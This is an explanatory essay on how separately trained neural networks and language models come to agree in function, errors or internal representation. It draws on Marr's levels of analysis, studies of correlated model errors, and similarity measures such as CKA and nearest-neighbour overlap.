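# Convergence of function, representation and algorithm in learned systems

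## Marr's levels and three ways two systems can agree

Convergence means that separately trained systems, or successive versions of one system, come to agree in some stated respect. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The main example is the artificial neural network, a large set of simple units that pass numbers to one another through adjustable weights. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Two networks that start from different random weights, or learn from different data, can end up alike, and researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy have asked how similar they become. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because some arguments there assume that a model and its successor, or a model and its users, use the same concepts. But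 systems can be alike in several ways, and evidence for one kind of similarity may be poor evidence for another.

Two adding machines show the difference. Each takes two whole numbers, stores them as decimal digits and displays their sum. The column machine adds the way children learn to at school. For 37 + 48, it adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. The counting machine starts at 37 and goes up by one, 48 times. Both display 85, and they give the same sum as each other for every other pair, so they agree in output. They also agree in representation, since each stores thirty-seven as a 3 and a 7. They differ in procedure, which a user could detect by timing them.

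We can replace the counting machine with a binary machine, which stores 37 as 100101 and 48 as 110000, adds column by column with carries, gets 1010101 and converts that to 85 for the display. It produces the same output as the column machine but uses a different representation. Whether the two machines follow the same procedure depends on how we describe it. "Add each column from the right and carry" fits both machines, while a list of the individual digit sums fits only one. It is hard to decide how much detail to include before calling two algorithms different.

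### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for these distinctions comes from vision research. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. Studying perception through neurons alone, he wrote, is like studying bird flight through feathers alone. He also faulted early AI research for treating a program that carried out a task as a theory of the task.

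Marr's worked example is a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the register does and why. It adds, and the laws of addition hold whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. To explain why it adds rather than multiplies, Marr looks to what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending back to zero. These are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr states that it is a mathematical theorem that they define addition. That is a little too strong, because addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, obeys all four. A further rule excludes it, for example that a one-cent item always raises the bill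 by exactly one cent. The method still works if one keeps adding constraints from the world that the function must satisfy until only one function is left.

The algorithmic level describes how the register adds. The designer chooses a representation for the input and output, and an algorithm that turns the input into the output. The common choice is Arabic numerals with the carrying rule. The implementation level describes the physical parts. A child adding on paper may be using the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors, and Marr mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses using the standard unbeatable algorithm. He thought the levels were only loosely coupled. What a device computes and the hardware available both influence the choice of algorithm, but neither determines it.

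The scheme began with four levels. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, distinguished the nature of a computation, the algorithms for it, the mechanisms an algorithm relies on, and the hardware. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrated this with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use a serial algorithm, the Fast Fourier transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates will carry out the same computation with a parallel, optical algorithm. The later version of the scheme omits the level of mechanisms, such as adders and memories, so the older version does not separate representation from algorithm either.

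### From one system to two

Marr designed the levels to explain one device at a time. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) notes that researchers traditionally used them to reverse-engineer biological behaviour, and uses them instead to compare machine-learning methods. Marr does compare systems in passing. Besides the child and the register, he discusses two algorithms that he and Poggio proposed for stereo vision, the matching of the two eyes' images to recover depth. Both algorithms had the same computational theory. Evidence from psychophysics, which measures how perception responds to controlled stimuli, persuaded him that the brain uses something close to the second algorithm, not the first. Psychophysics can provide such evidence because different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" near the limits of their performance, or when they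 lack critical information. A difference in procedure can therefore show up in output, though perhaps only under those conditions. Marr does not supply a test for when two representations, or two algorithms, are the same. It was enough for his purposes to say that the child "may" be using the register's algorithm and that the brain uses "roughly" the second stereo algorithm.

Agreement in function is not enough for a comparison, as a dispute from 1985 shows. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had argued that a model of memory which spreads each item over many units differs from one with localised storage only at the level of implementation, in part because the distributed model can compute nothing that the localised one cannot. Rumelhart and McClelland, whose model he was criticising, replied in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985) that equivalence in what two models can compute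 is "too weak" for anyone who wants to know about representations and procedures. For example, two sorting programs can return the same ordered list even though the running time of one grows exponentially with the length of the list and that of the other grows in proportion to the length times its logarithm.

Marr put representation and algorithm on one level, but his own account of representation shows why they also need to be separated. A representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background. Decimal notation makes powers of ten easy to recognize, binary notation does the same for powers of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. These differences exist before anyone chooses an algorithm, and a given representation usually allows several algorithms, as with the column machine and the counting machine.

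In a neural network, a representation is the internal state that the network assigns to an input, usually a vector (a list of numbers) of unit activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) also separates representation from algorithm when it divides research on the insides of networks into two kinds. Semantic interpretation studies which properties of the input a network represents and uses, and algorithmic interpretation studies what operations the network performs on those representations. Davies and Khakzar warn that without some such interpretation, Marr's middle level applies to a trained network only trivially. The vectors would count as the representation, and the forward pass, the whole run of arithmetic from input to output, would count as the algorithm. This would be useless for comparing systems, because any two networks with the same architecture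 would share an algorithm whatever they had learned, and two networks with different architectures would almost never share one.

A related mistake is to treat a comparison of training methods as a comparison of trained networks. In their analysis of DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, Hamrick and Mohamed place the learning rule, which adjusts the system's estimates of future reward, at the algorithmic level and the network's architecture at the implementation level. This is a reasonable way to discuss DQN's design, but, as Davies and Khakzar observe, it leaves open what the trained network represents and what procedure it follows. Two copies of DQN agree at the algorithmic level in this sense even before training. Hamrick and Mohamed did consider splitting the algorithmic level in two, following the four-level scheme, although the extra division in that scheme was between algorithm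 and mechanism.

Marr's top level covers why a system computes a particular function as well as which function it computes. Poggio recalls that he and Marr started with three levels (the organism's behaviour, algorithms, and single cells and circuits), and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) explains what this change added, using the example of the neural integrator, a brainstem circuit that helps to move the eyes to the right position. The circuit takes inputs that code eye velocity and produces outputs that code eye position by integrating, which amounts to adding up velocity over time. Integration suits this task because the change in an eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so the circuit mirrors a relation in the thing it controls.

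Some philosophers read Marr differently, taking the computational level to specify mainly a mathematical function. Bechtel and Shagrir concede that Marr never discusses mirroring explicitly; they reconstruct the idea from his theories of edge detection and stereo vision. The claim that the level includes a "why" of some kind is harder to dispute, because Marr says so outright in the cash register passage.

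Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a stated set, whatever happens inside them. Behavioural equivalence is therefore weaker than agreement at the computational level. For example, an ordinary adder and a clock-face adder give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers with a sum below twelve, but they solve different problems. Given 9 + 5, the ordinary adder returns 14 and the clock-face adder returns 2.

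Language models provide a less artificial case. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) treats the training objective, predicting the next word or part of a word, as the problem a language model solves. It argues that a model should therefore do better when the correct answer is common text, even on tasks where frequency should not matter. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Tests using only lists of thirty letters would have shown near-perfect agreement between GPT-4 and a program that counts.

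### Whether the lower levels stay apart

Bechtel and Shagrir defend a separate job for each level. The computational level ties the function to the environment, and the implementation level identifies the parts and operations that carry it out. Critics of the middle level hold that a full account of the parts already explains the phenomenon, since any working device has some particular organisation. Bechtel and Shagrir answer that engineers and scientists look for patterns of organisation that produce the same result in different materials. For example, two components that inhibit each other can, over a broad range of settings, act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has fallen well below that point. Biologists have found this loop many times in gene regulatory networks. Because the analysis of the loop does not depend on what the two components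 are, two devices with no parts in common can share the pattern, and comparing them requires a level above the parts.

Neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels, as Ku and colleagues remark. Ku and colleagues assign circuits, the groups of units that together produce some behaviour, to the implementation level, whereas Davies and Khakzar treat discovering them as algorithmic interpretation. The same finding can therefore count as evidence about either level, depending on whose classification is used.

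Rumelhart and McClelland had already identified a deeper difficulty, which is that no algorithm stated in convenient terms may fit a trained network exactly. A program in a high-level language such as Pascal corresponds exactly to the low-level code compiled from it, but code written directly at the low level need not have an exact high-level counterpart. Nobody compiles a trained network from a high-level description, so there may only be approximate descriptions of it, good in some conditions and bad in others, as Newtonian mechanics is an approximation to quantum theory.

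McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argues that how many layers of organisation a system has is an empirical question about that system. An ordinary computer has several, with programs running on top of other programs. On this view, Marr's levels are three kinds of question that one can ask about any layer: what its structure is, what it contributes to the working of the whole, and how its basic parts are realised. The blurring is then a limited problem. Anyone who says that two networks share an algorithm has to say at which layer, and has to expect an approximate fit, but can still distinguish the information a network holds in a given state from the operations it performs on that information.

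### What a claim of convergence must specify

A claim that two systems converge is definite only if it specifies the systems, the respect in which they agree, the range of inputs over which they agree, and the tolerance, meaning how much disagreement still counts as agreement.

The systems compared may be two models, a model and a person, or an earlier and a later version of one model. Evidence about one pairing may not carry over to another, because two models trained on the same text could share a mistake that no person makes.

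Even when the data are clear, it can be hard to tell whether two systems agree in function, representation or algorithm. Ku and colleagues describe work in which GPT-4 rated how similar pairs of colours are, and its ratings produced an arrangement much like the one from human ratings. The ratings are outputs, so we can only infer from them that the model represents colour as people do. Showing that it arrives at its judgements in the same way would take a further step.

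McClamrock argues that an adder that overflows only on enormous numbers is, for most purposes, still an adder, while one that overflows on anything above 7 probably is not. He requires the ideal description to match the real behaviour in "some normal range of working conditions". For learned systems, that range is often disputed, because people want to use agreement on today's inputs to predict agreement on inputs that nobody has tried.

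McClamrock doubts that any general rule determines how close the match must be, and it is difficult to see where such a rule would come from. The tolerance has to depend on the purpose of the comparison. A complete claim about Marr's child and cash register might be that both add the columns from right to left and carry, for whole numbers of up to six digits, apart from an occasional slip by the child. If the claim omitted any of these parts, two people could accept it while believing different things.

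### Ontological crises and value identification

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations that a system uses to model the world. An ontological crisis, which Peter de Blanc described in 2011, is a change of world model after which the terms that defined a goal no longer refer clearly. For example, many chemists in the 1780s thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric. Imagine a machine from that time with the goal of keeping the amount of caloric in a building constant. If the machine comes to model heat as the motion of molecules, nothing in its new model is caloric. What happens to the goal then depends on whether the new model contains anything that corresponds to the old term in the situations the machine will actually meet. Agreement in output does not settle this, even if the old and new models predict the same thermometer readings.

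Value identification is the task of picking out what people actually value so that a machine can have it as its goal. One hope is that a model trained on a large amount of human writing has already learned to represent these values, which would leave engineers the smaller task of finding the representation and directing the machine towards it. A model that answers moral questions as most people would agrees with them in output, but only on the questions asked. The hope requires a representation inside the model that covers the same cases as human values do, including cases nobody has yet put to it.

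## Agreement in behaviour

Two learned systems are easiest to compare by their behaviour, because this requires only their inputs and outputs. When a company lets people query a language model but keeps its weights private, outsiders can compare the model with others only by its behaviour.

### Functional equivalence and its weaker forms

Two systems f and g are behaviourally (or functionally) equivalent over a set of inputs N if f(n) = g(n) for every n in N. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) states this definition for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If N is finite, running both systems on every member determines whether they are equivalent. If N is infinite, no general procedure can determine this for arbitrary programs. Sohail and Ali call behavioural equivalence the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms. In one of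 their examples, a program that searches through whole numbers for solutions to 2ⁿ − 7 = x² and returns the largest x it finds, 181, is equivalent to a program that returns 181 without calculating anything.

The definition also depends on what counts as an output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but users usually see only one answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes two models choosing between two options, one with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, the other with 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ although their probabilities are nearly identical. Two models that give the same option probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 have the same top answer, although the first is almost certain and the second is close to guessing.

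Nobody can run a language model on every possible text, so in practice researchers test weaker relations. The simplest is equality on a finite test set. If the test items are a random sample from some distribution D, agreement on all of them is also evidence that the probability of f(x) ≠ g(x) is small for an x drawn from D. For example, after 1,000 random items without a disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate under D is below about 0.3%, but the result implies nothing about inputs that D never produces.

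Equal accuracy is an even weaker form of agreement, because it compares each system with an answer key and not with the other system. A finite test set can mislead here too. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) for each of two sizes of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For the smaller model, the error rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on the underlying distribution. Most of the apparent difference between those runs came from the particular items in the test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

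Even exactly equal accuracy permits a lot of disagreement. Two models that both score 90% can disagree on up to 20% of the items, and two that both score 50% can disagree on all of them. In this invented test of ten questions with four options each, all three models score 60%:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | C | B | D | A | B | C | D | B | A |
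| Model X | A | C | B | D | A | B | A | B | C | D |
| Model Y | C | B | D | A | A | B | C | D | B | A |
| Model Z | A | C | B | D | A | B | D | C | A | B |

Models X and Y give the same answer only to questions 5 and 6. Models X and Z fail on the same four questions but never choose the same wrong option.

Agreement in errors therefore has two parts, failing on the same items and giving the same wrong answers. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, covers only the first. Let c_obs be the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would reach c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) by chance, and error consistency is

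k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

For X and Y, c_obs is 0.2 and c_exp is 0.52, so k is −0.67. For X and Z, k is 1, the highest possible value, although they disagree on four questions out of ten. Goel and colleagues replaced k with CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement. The equation has the same form, but c_obs is now the probability that the two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the probability that they would do so if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means that the models agree as much as two independent models of the same accuracy would. If each model in the table is certain of its answers, CAPA is −0.36 for X and Y and 0.32 for X and Z.

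### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to show that two systems could agree over a huge range of inputs and have no processing in common. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. In his thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that people could type within an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is finite because people can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After each further reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, until the hour ends.

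The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The programmers could also fill the list with what his Aunt Bertha would say. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that they would then have to record her timing too. She would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge could notice if the machine did not.

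The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. Block himself considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour-long test, more than the number of particles in the universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that the table is finite but would not fit inside the observed universe, and that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates how long a test such a machine could pass given the laws of physics. His *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises the result as a limit of a few seconds.

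Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. That seems right as far as it goes. He adds that anyone who amends the definition to exclude methods whose resource requirements explode has put a condition on internal processing and so conceded his point. McDermott objects that an automatic procedure might produce the table by optimising a program that models a human mind, and argues that we should then grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the program. This challenges Block's verdict about intelligence, but it does less to show that the processing is the same, because the table retrieves each reply during the conversation and the original program works it out.

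Physical possibility matters more for trained systems than it did to Block. A network of limited size that can hold an open-ended conversation cannot store a separate reply for every possible history, so it must exploit regularities. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the analogy of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot supply 13 × 12. But ruling out the giant table still leaves every compact procedure possible. The column and counting machines for addition are both small enough to build, yet they work differently. The physical objection also does not apply when the tested range is small. A benchmark of 10,000 questions needs a table of only 10,000 entries, and a language model trained on those questions may have memorised many of the answers.

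### What training leaves open

Real networks can also perform alike on a standard test and then behave differently on new inputs, as McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies saw the same training examples and differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top.

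On the standard test, MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. Of the 9,815 items, there were 6,526 that all 100 copies got right and 526 that they all got wrong. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic test designed to detect models that rely on shallow cues. One such cue is word overlap. A model that relies on it labels one sentence as following from another if all its words appear in the other. This usually works on ordinary text, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would have given 50%.

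The copies gave reasonably consistent results on five of the six main categories in HANS. The large differences appeared on items where word overlap gives the wrong answer, so that a model using syntax and a model using overlap must answer differently. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that did well on these items and those that did badly also occupy separate regions of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the training error for every setting of the weights.

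D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution. This differs from a flaw in the data that misleads every good predictor. For example, doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a network trained on their photographs does best by using the ink. Flaws like this should make networks from the same pipeline fail in the same way, whereas underspecification should make them fail in different ways, depending on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps in training.

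To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different seeds. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, yet the average pair disagreed on 16% of the images. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy fell to 19.7% and its standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, accuracy was 25.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but the average pair disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 24.5% for standard images of the same kinds of object.

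The ObjectNet result also shows some agreement. The average pair of networks gave the same label to 49% of the images, and both can have been correct on at most 26%. They must therefore have given the same wrong label to at least 23% of the images, which is a lot with over a hundred labels to choose from. Runs of a larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, disagreed less often, on 25% of ObjectNet images, but this was still more than twice their disagreement rate on the matching standard images.

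D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. Two of them had nearly identical calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, on all four camera types used in training, so the standard test would have given a hospital no reason to prefer one. On a fifth camera type, their calibration differed markedly.

### Shared errors in language models

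Those experiments varied the seed and kept the rest of the pipeline almost fixed. Large language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, even though they also differ in data, size and training methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. It uses data from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions) and HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). The average was 42% on HuggingFace and 60% on HELM, compared with 12.7% and 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. Two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. An undisclosed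 connection seems more likely in this case than independent convergence.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. After they controlled for these factors, pairs of more accurate models still agreed more when wrong. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. On two sets of difficult questions, similarity rose with capability but only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

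Wrong labels might explain some of the errors that models share. McCoy and colleagues noticed that some of the items all their BERTs missed were arguably mislabelled. When a label is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and be scored as making the same error. Mislabelled items make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes as models improve.

The choice of baseline also matters. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates chance agreement for each question from the wrong answers that other models give. The correction can be large. If one wrong option attracts 80% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each, two models that err independently will choose the same one 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), which is more than the HELM average.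 Someone who wants to know whether two particular models are unusually alike should apply the correction. But it also removes the agreement that arises when nearly all models choose the same wrong option, which is itself a form of convergence.

Answer format can also create apparent structure. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in which questions 24 models got right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the content. The pattern also depended on a single small model.

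Results from 2026 cover newer models and other kinds of task, and they vary widely:

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Multiple-choice questions on law | Failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging which of two answers is better | Mean error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, 0.07 between leading and open-weight models |
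| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 568 forecasting questions | Mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 62 tasks scored for deviation | Correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, 0.90 on average within a group of other models |

Majority voting among models cancels errors only when the models err in different ways. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

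*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) fits the earlier trend, since the leading models were more accurate and shared more of their errors, but the experiment does not identify the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares its forecasting figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but some correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does not fit the trend, because the pair with the lowest deviations was the one whose deviations were almost unrelated, though this is only one pair on 62 tasks. Still, a Claude and a Gemini model had an error correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study, so a single figure for how similar two model families are would mean little unless the task is also given.

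*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude on 46 hard science questions, using a baseline that preserved each model's tendency to choose particular wrong options. The models shared some confident errors, but one comparison used only 12 shared wrong items and was not statistically significant.

### From tested inputs to new ones

Two systems that give the same answers on a test may still disagree on other inputs. If we assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the test items, sampling theory bounds the rate of disagreement. This is enough for a postal service comparing two machines that read addresses, provided that handwriting does not change. Relying on agreement in situations unlike any in the test requires a stronger assumption about how the systems generalise.

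A finite test can settle every case if we know in advance what kind of function we are testing. For example, two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. Shared errors don't reliably give us this knowledge about neural networks. Goel and colleagues cite an argument by Geirhos and colleagues that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can serve as a proxy for mechanism. But similar mistakes can also come from a tempting wrong option, a faulty answer key or a habit of choosing one letter, and an investigator has to exclude these before inferring a common mechanism. Even a shared origin may not restrict the possibilities enough. McCoy and colleagues' networks had the same architecture, pretrained weights and training examples, but still gave different answers about whether the lawyer had visited the doctor.

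## Agreement in representation

Researchers who have two networks' weights can record the activations that the same inputs produce in a layer of each network and compare them. Comparing them unit by unit fails because the numbering of units within a layer is arbitrary. If an image classifier has a layer of 500 units and an engineer swaps units 17 and 240, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the network still computes exactly the same function. Training settles on one of these orderings by chance, so there is no reason to expect unit 17 to respond to the same pictures in two classifiers. When the layers differ in width (number of units), their units cannot all be paired one to one.

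Before comparing two networks, we have to decide which changes to the activations, called permitted transformations, will not count as differences. Permitting more transformations makes agreement easier to reach but less informative. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this choice is part of the claim. Two researchers who permit different transformations have tested different hypotheses, even if both report that some networks share a representation.

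### From reordered units to shared neighbours

The strictest rule permits only reordering (permutation) of units, so two networks agree only if each unit in one has a counterpart in the other that responds the same way to every input.

A looser rule also permits rotation. One network might record how furry an animal is on unit 1 alone, while another spreads the same information equally over units 1 and 2. An input at (1, 0) in the first network is then at about (0.71, 0.71) in the second. Rotation changes the coordinates but preserves every distance and angle between inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues for permitting rotation because, with the usual random starting weights, rotating the activations does not change what training is likely to produce. The paper also permits uniform scaling, which multiplies all activations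 by the same number.

One can also permit any invertible linear map A, meaning any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that can be undone. A good argument for this is that the next layer can undo the map. That layer multiplies the activations X by a matrix of weights W. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, the product is still XW, so the network's output stays the same.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps can make every comparison come out the same. Suppose a layer has three units and is tested on three inputs, none of whose activation vectors is a linear combination of the other two. An invertible linear map can then turn these vectors into any other three with that property. One network may place a cat near a dog and far from a bus, and another may place the cat near the bus, but the score rates them as perfectly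 alike. The same thing can happen whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, and some image networks have layers with more units than their training sets have images.

The rule also discards the pattern of distances between inputs, because stretching the space arbitrarily would destroy it. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar patterns of distances, because their activations vary most along similar directions.

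Comparing only nearest neighbours permits any change, including bending the space, that keeps each input's nearest neighbours the same. But it rules out some changes that the linear rule permits. For example, if three inputs are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is the nearest neighbour of the first. Tripling the first coordinate, which is an invertible linear map, moves the second input to (3, 0), so the third becomes the nearest. Two networks can therefore match under the linear rule but have different nearest neighbours, or the reverse.

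A transformer (the design behind most language models) ordinarily computes attention from the dot products of "query" and "key" vectors. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves these products unchanged, so the model computes the same function, but the angles between keys can change. Yao and colleagues conclude that such an angle is a property of how the weights are written, not of the function. They accept that it could still be a fact about what training produces if researchers showed that it recurs across training runs.

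### Two scores on four pictures

Two scores dominate the literature. For centered kernel alignment (CKA), let X be a table with one row per input and one column per unit of the first network, and Y the same for the second network. Shift each column so that its mean is zero. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result lies between 0 and 1. The same number comes from comparing the two tables of similarities between inputs, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, so CKA measures how far the networks place the same inputs in the same pattern of similarities. Rotation and uniform scaling leave it unchanged, but stretching a single direction generally does not. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA could match up the corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, which earlier scores had failed to do.

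The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) starts from N(i), the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first network, and N′(i), the same set in the second network. For n inputs,

mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k,

which is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

Here are three invented networks, each with a single unit, and the activation each gives to four pictures:

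| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 23 |
| Network B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| Network C | 0 | 20 | 21 | 23 |

With one unit, CKA is the squared correlation. The mean for A is 7, so its shifted activations are −7, −5, −4 and 16. B's are −6, −3, −7 and 16. Their products sum to 341 and their squares to 346 and 350, so CKA is 341² / (346 × 350) = 0.96. For C the shifted activations are −16, 4, 5 and 7, and CKA between A and C is 184² / (346 × 346) = 0.28.

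When k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour in network A is the dog, the dog's is the horse, the horse's is the dog, and the bus's is the horse. Network C has the same four neighbours and network B has a different one for each item, so the score is 1 for A and C, and 0 for A and B.

So A and B are nearly identical by CKA but have nothing in common by the nearest-neighbour score. The large gap between the bus and the animals dominates CKA, and that gap is similar in A and B. The nearest-neighbour score depends on the small distances among the animals, where A and B differ. Setting k = 2 reverses the order of the nearest-neighbour scores, giving 0.875 for A and B and 0.75 for A and C. These scores are less impressive than they look because, with only three other pictures to choose from, two unrelated networks would share two-thirds of their two nearest neighbours on average by chance.

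### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows of the same world, and a network that models either set well enough should recover something of that world.

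Huh and colleagues cite some earlier evidence of shared representations from stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained map and check whether the combined network still works. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together two image networks, one trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places, and performance stayed good. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

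Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by how well they did on a range of image tasks and measured mKNN within each group, using photographs of places. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, and the representations of the weak models differed from one another in many ways.

Their other experiment compared vision models with language models. The two kinds cannot take the same input, so Huh and colleagues used images from Wikipedia with their captions. They computed the neighbours of each image in the vision model and the neighbours of its caption in the language model, and counted the overlap. The overlap was larger for better language models and for better vision models. CLIP, a vision model whose training includes captions, had a larger overlap with the language models than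 the other vision models did, but its overlap fell after further training to classify images.

The hypothesis goes beyond these results because it also specifies what the models converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that scores based on covariance cannot settle this, citing the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a state in an animal's brain occurs both when the animal sees a cow and when it sees a horse in poor light, these correlations alone do not determine whether the state represents only cows or a wider category that includes badly lit horses. Similarly, two models might place huskies near snow because of what huskies are or because of where people photograph them, and the similarity score would be the same. Huh and colleagues themselves note that different senses carry different information (touch conveys shape but not colour), which may prevent some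 representations from becoming identical.

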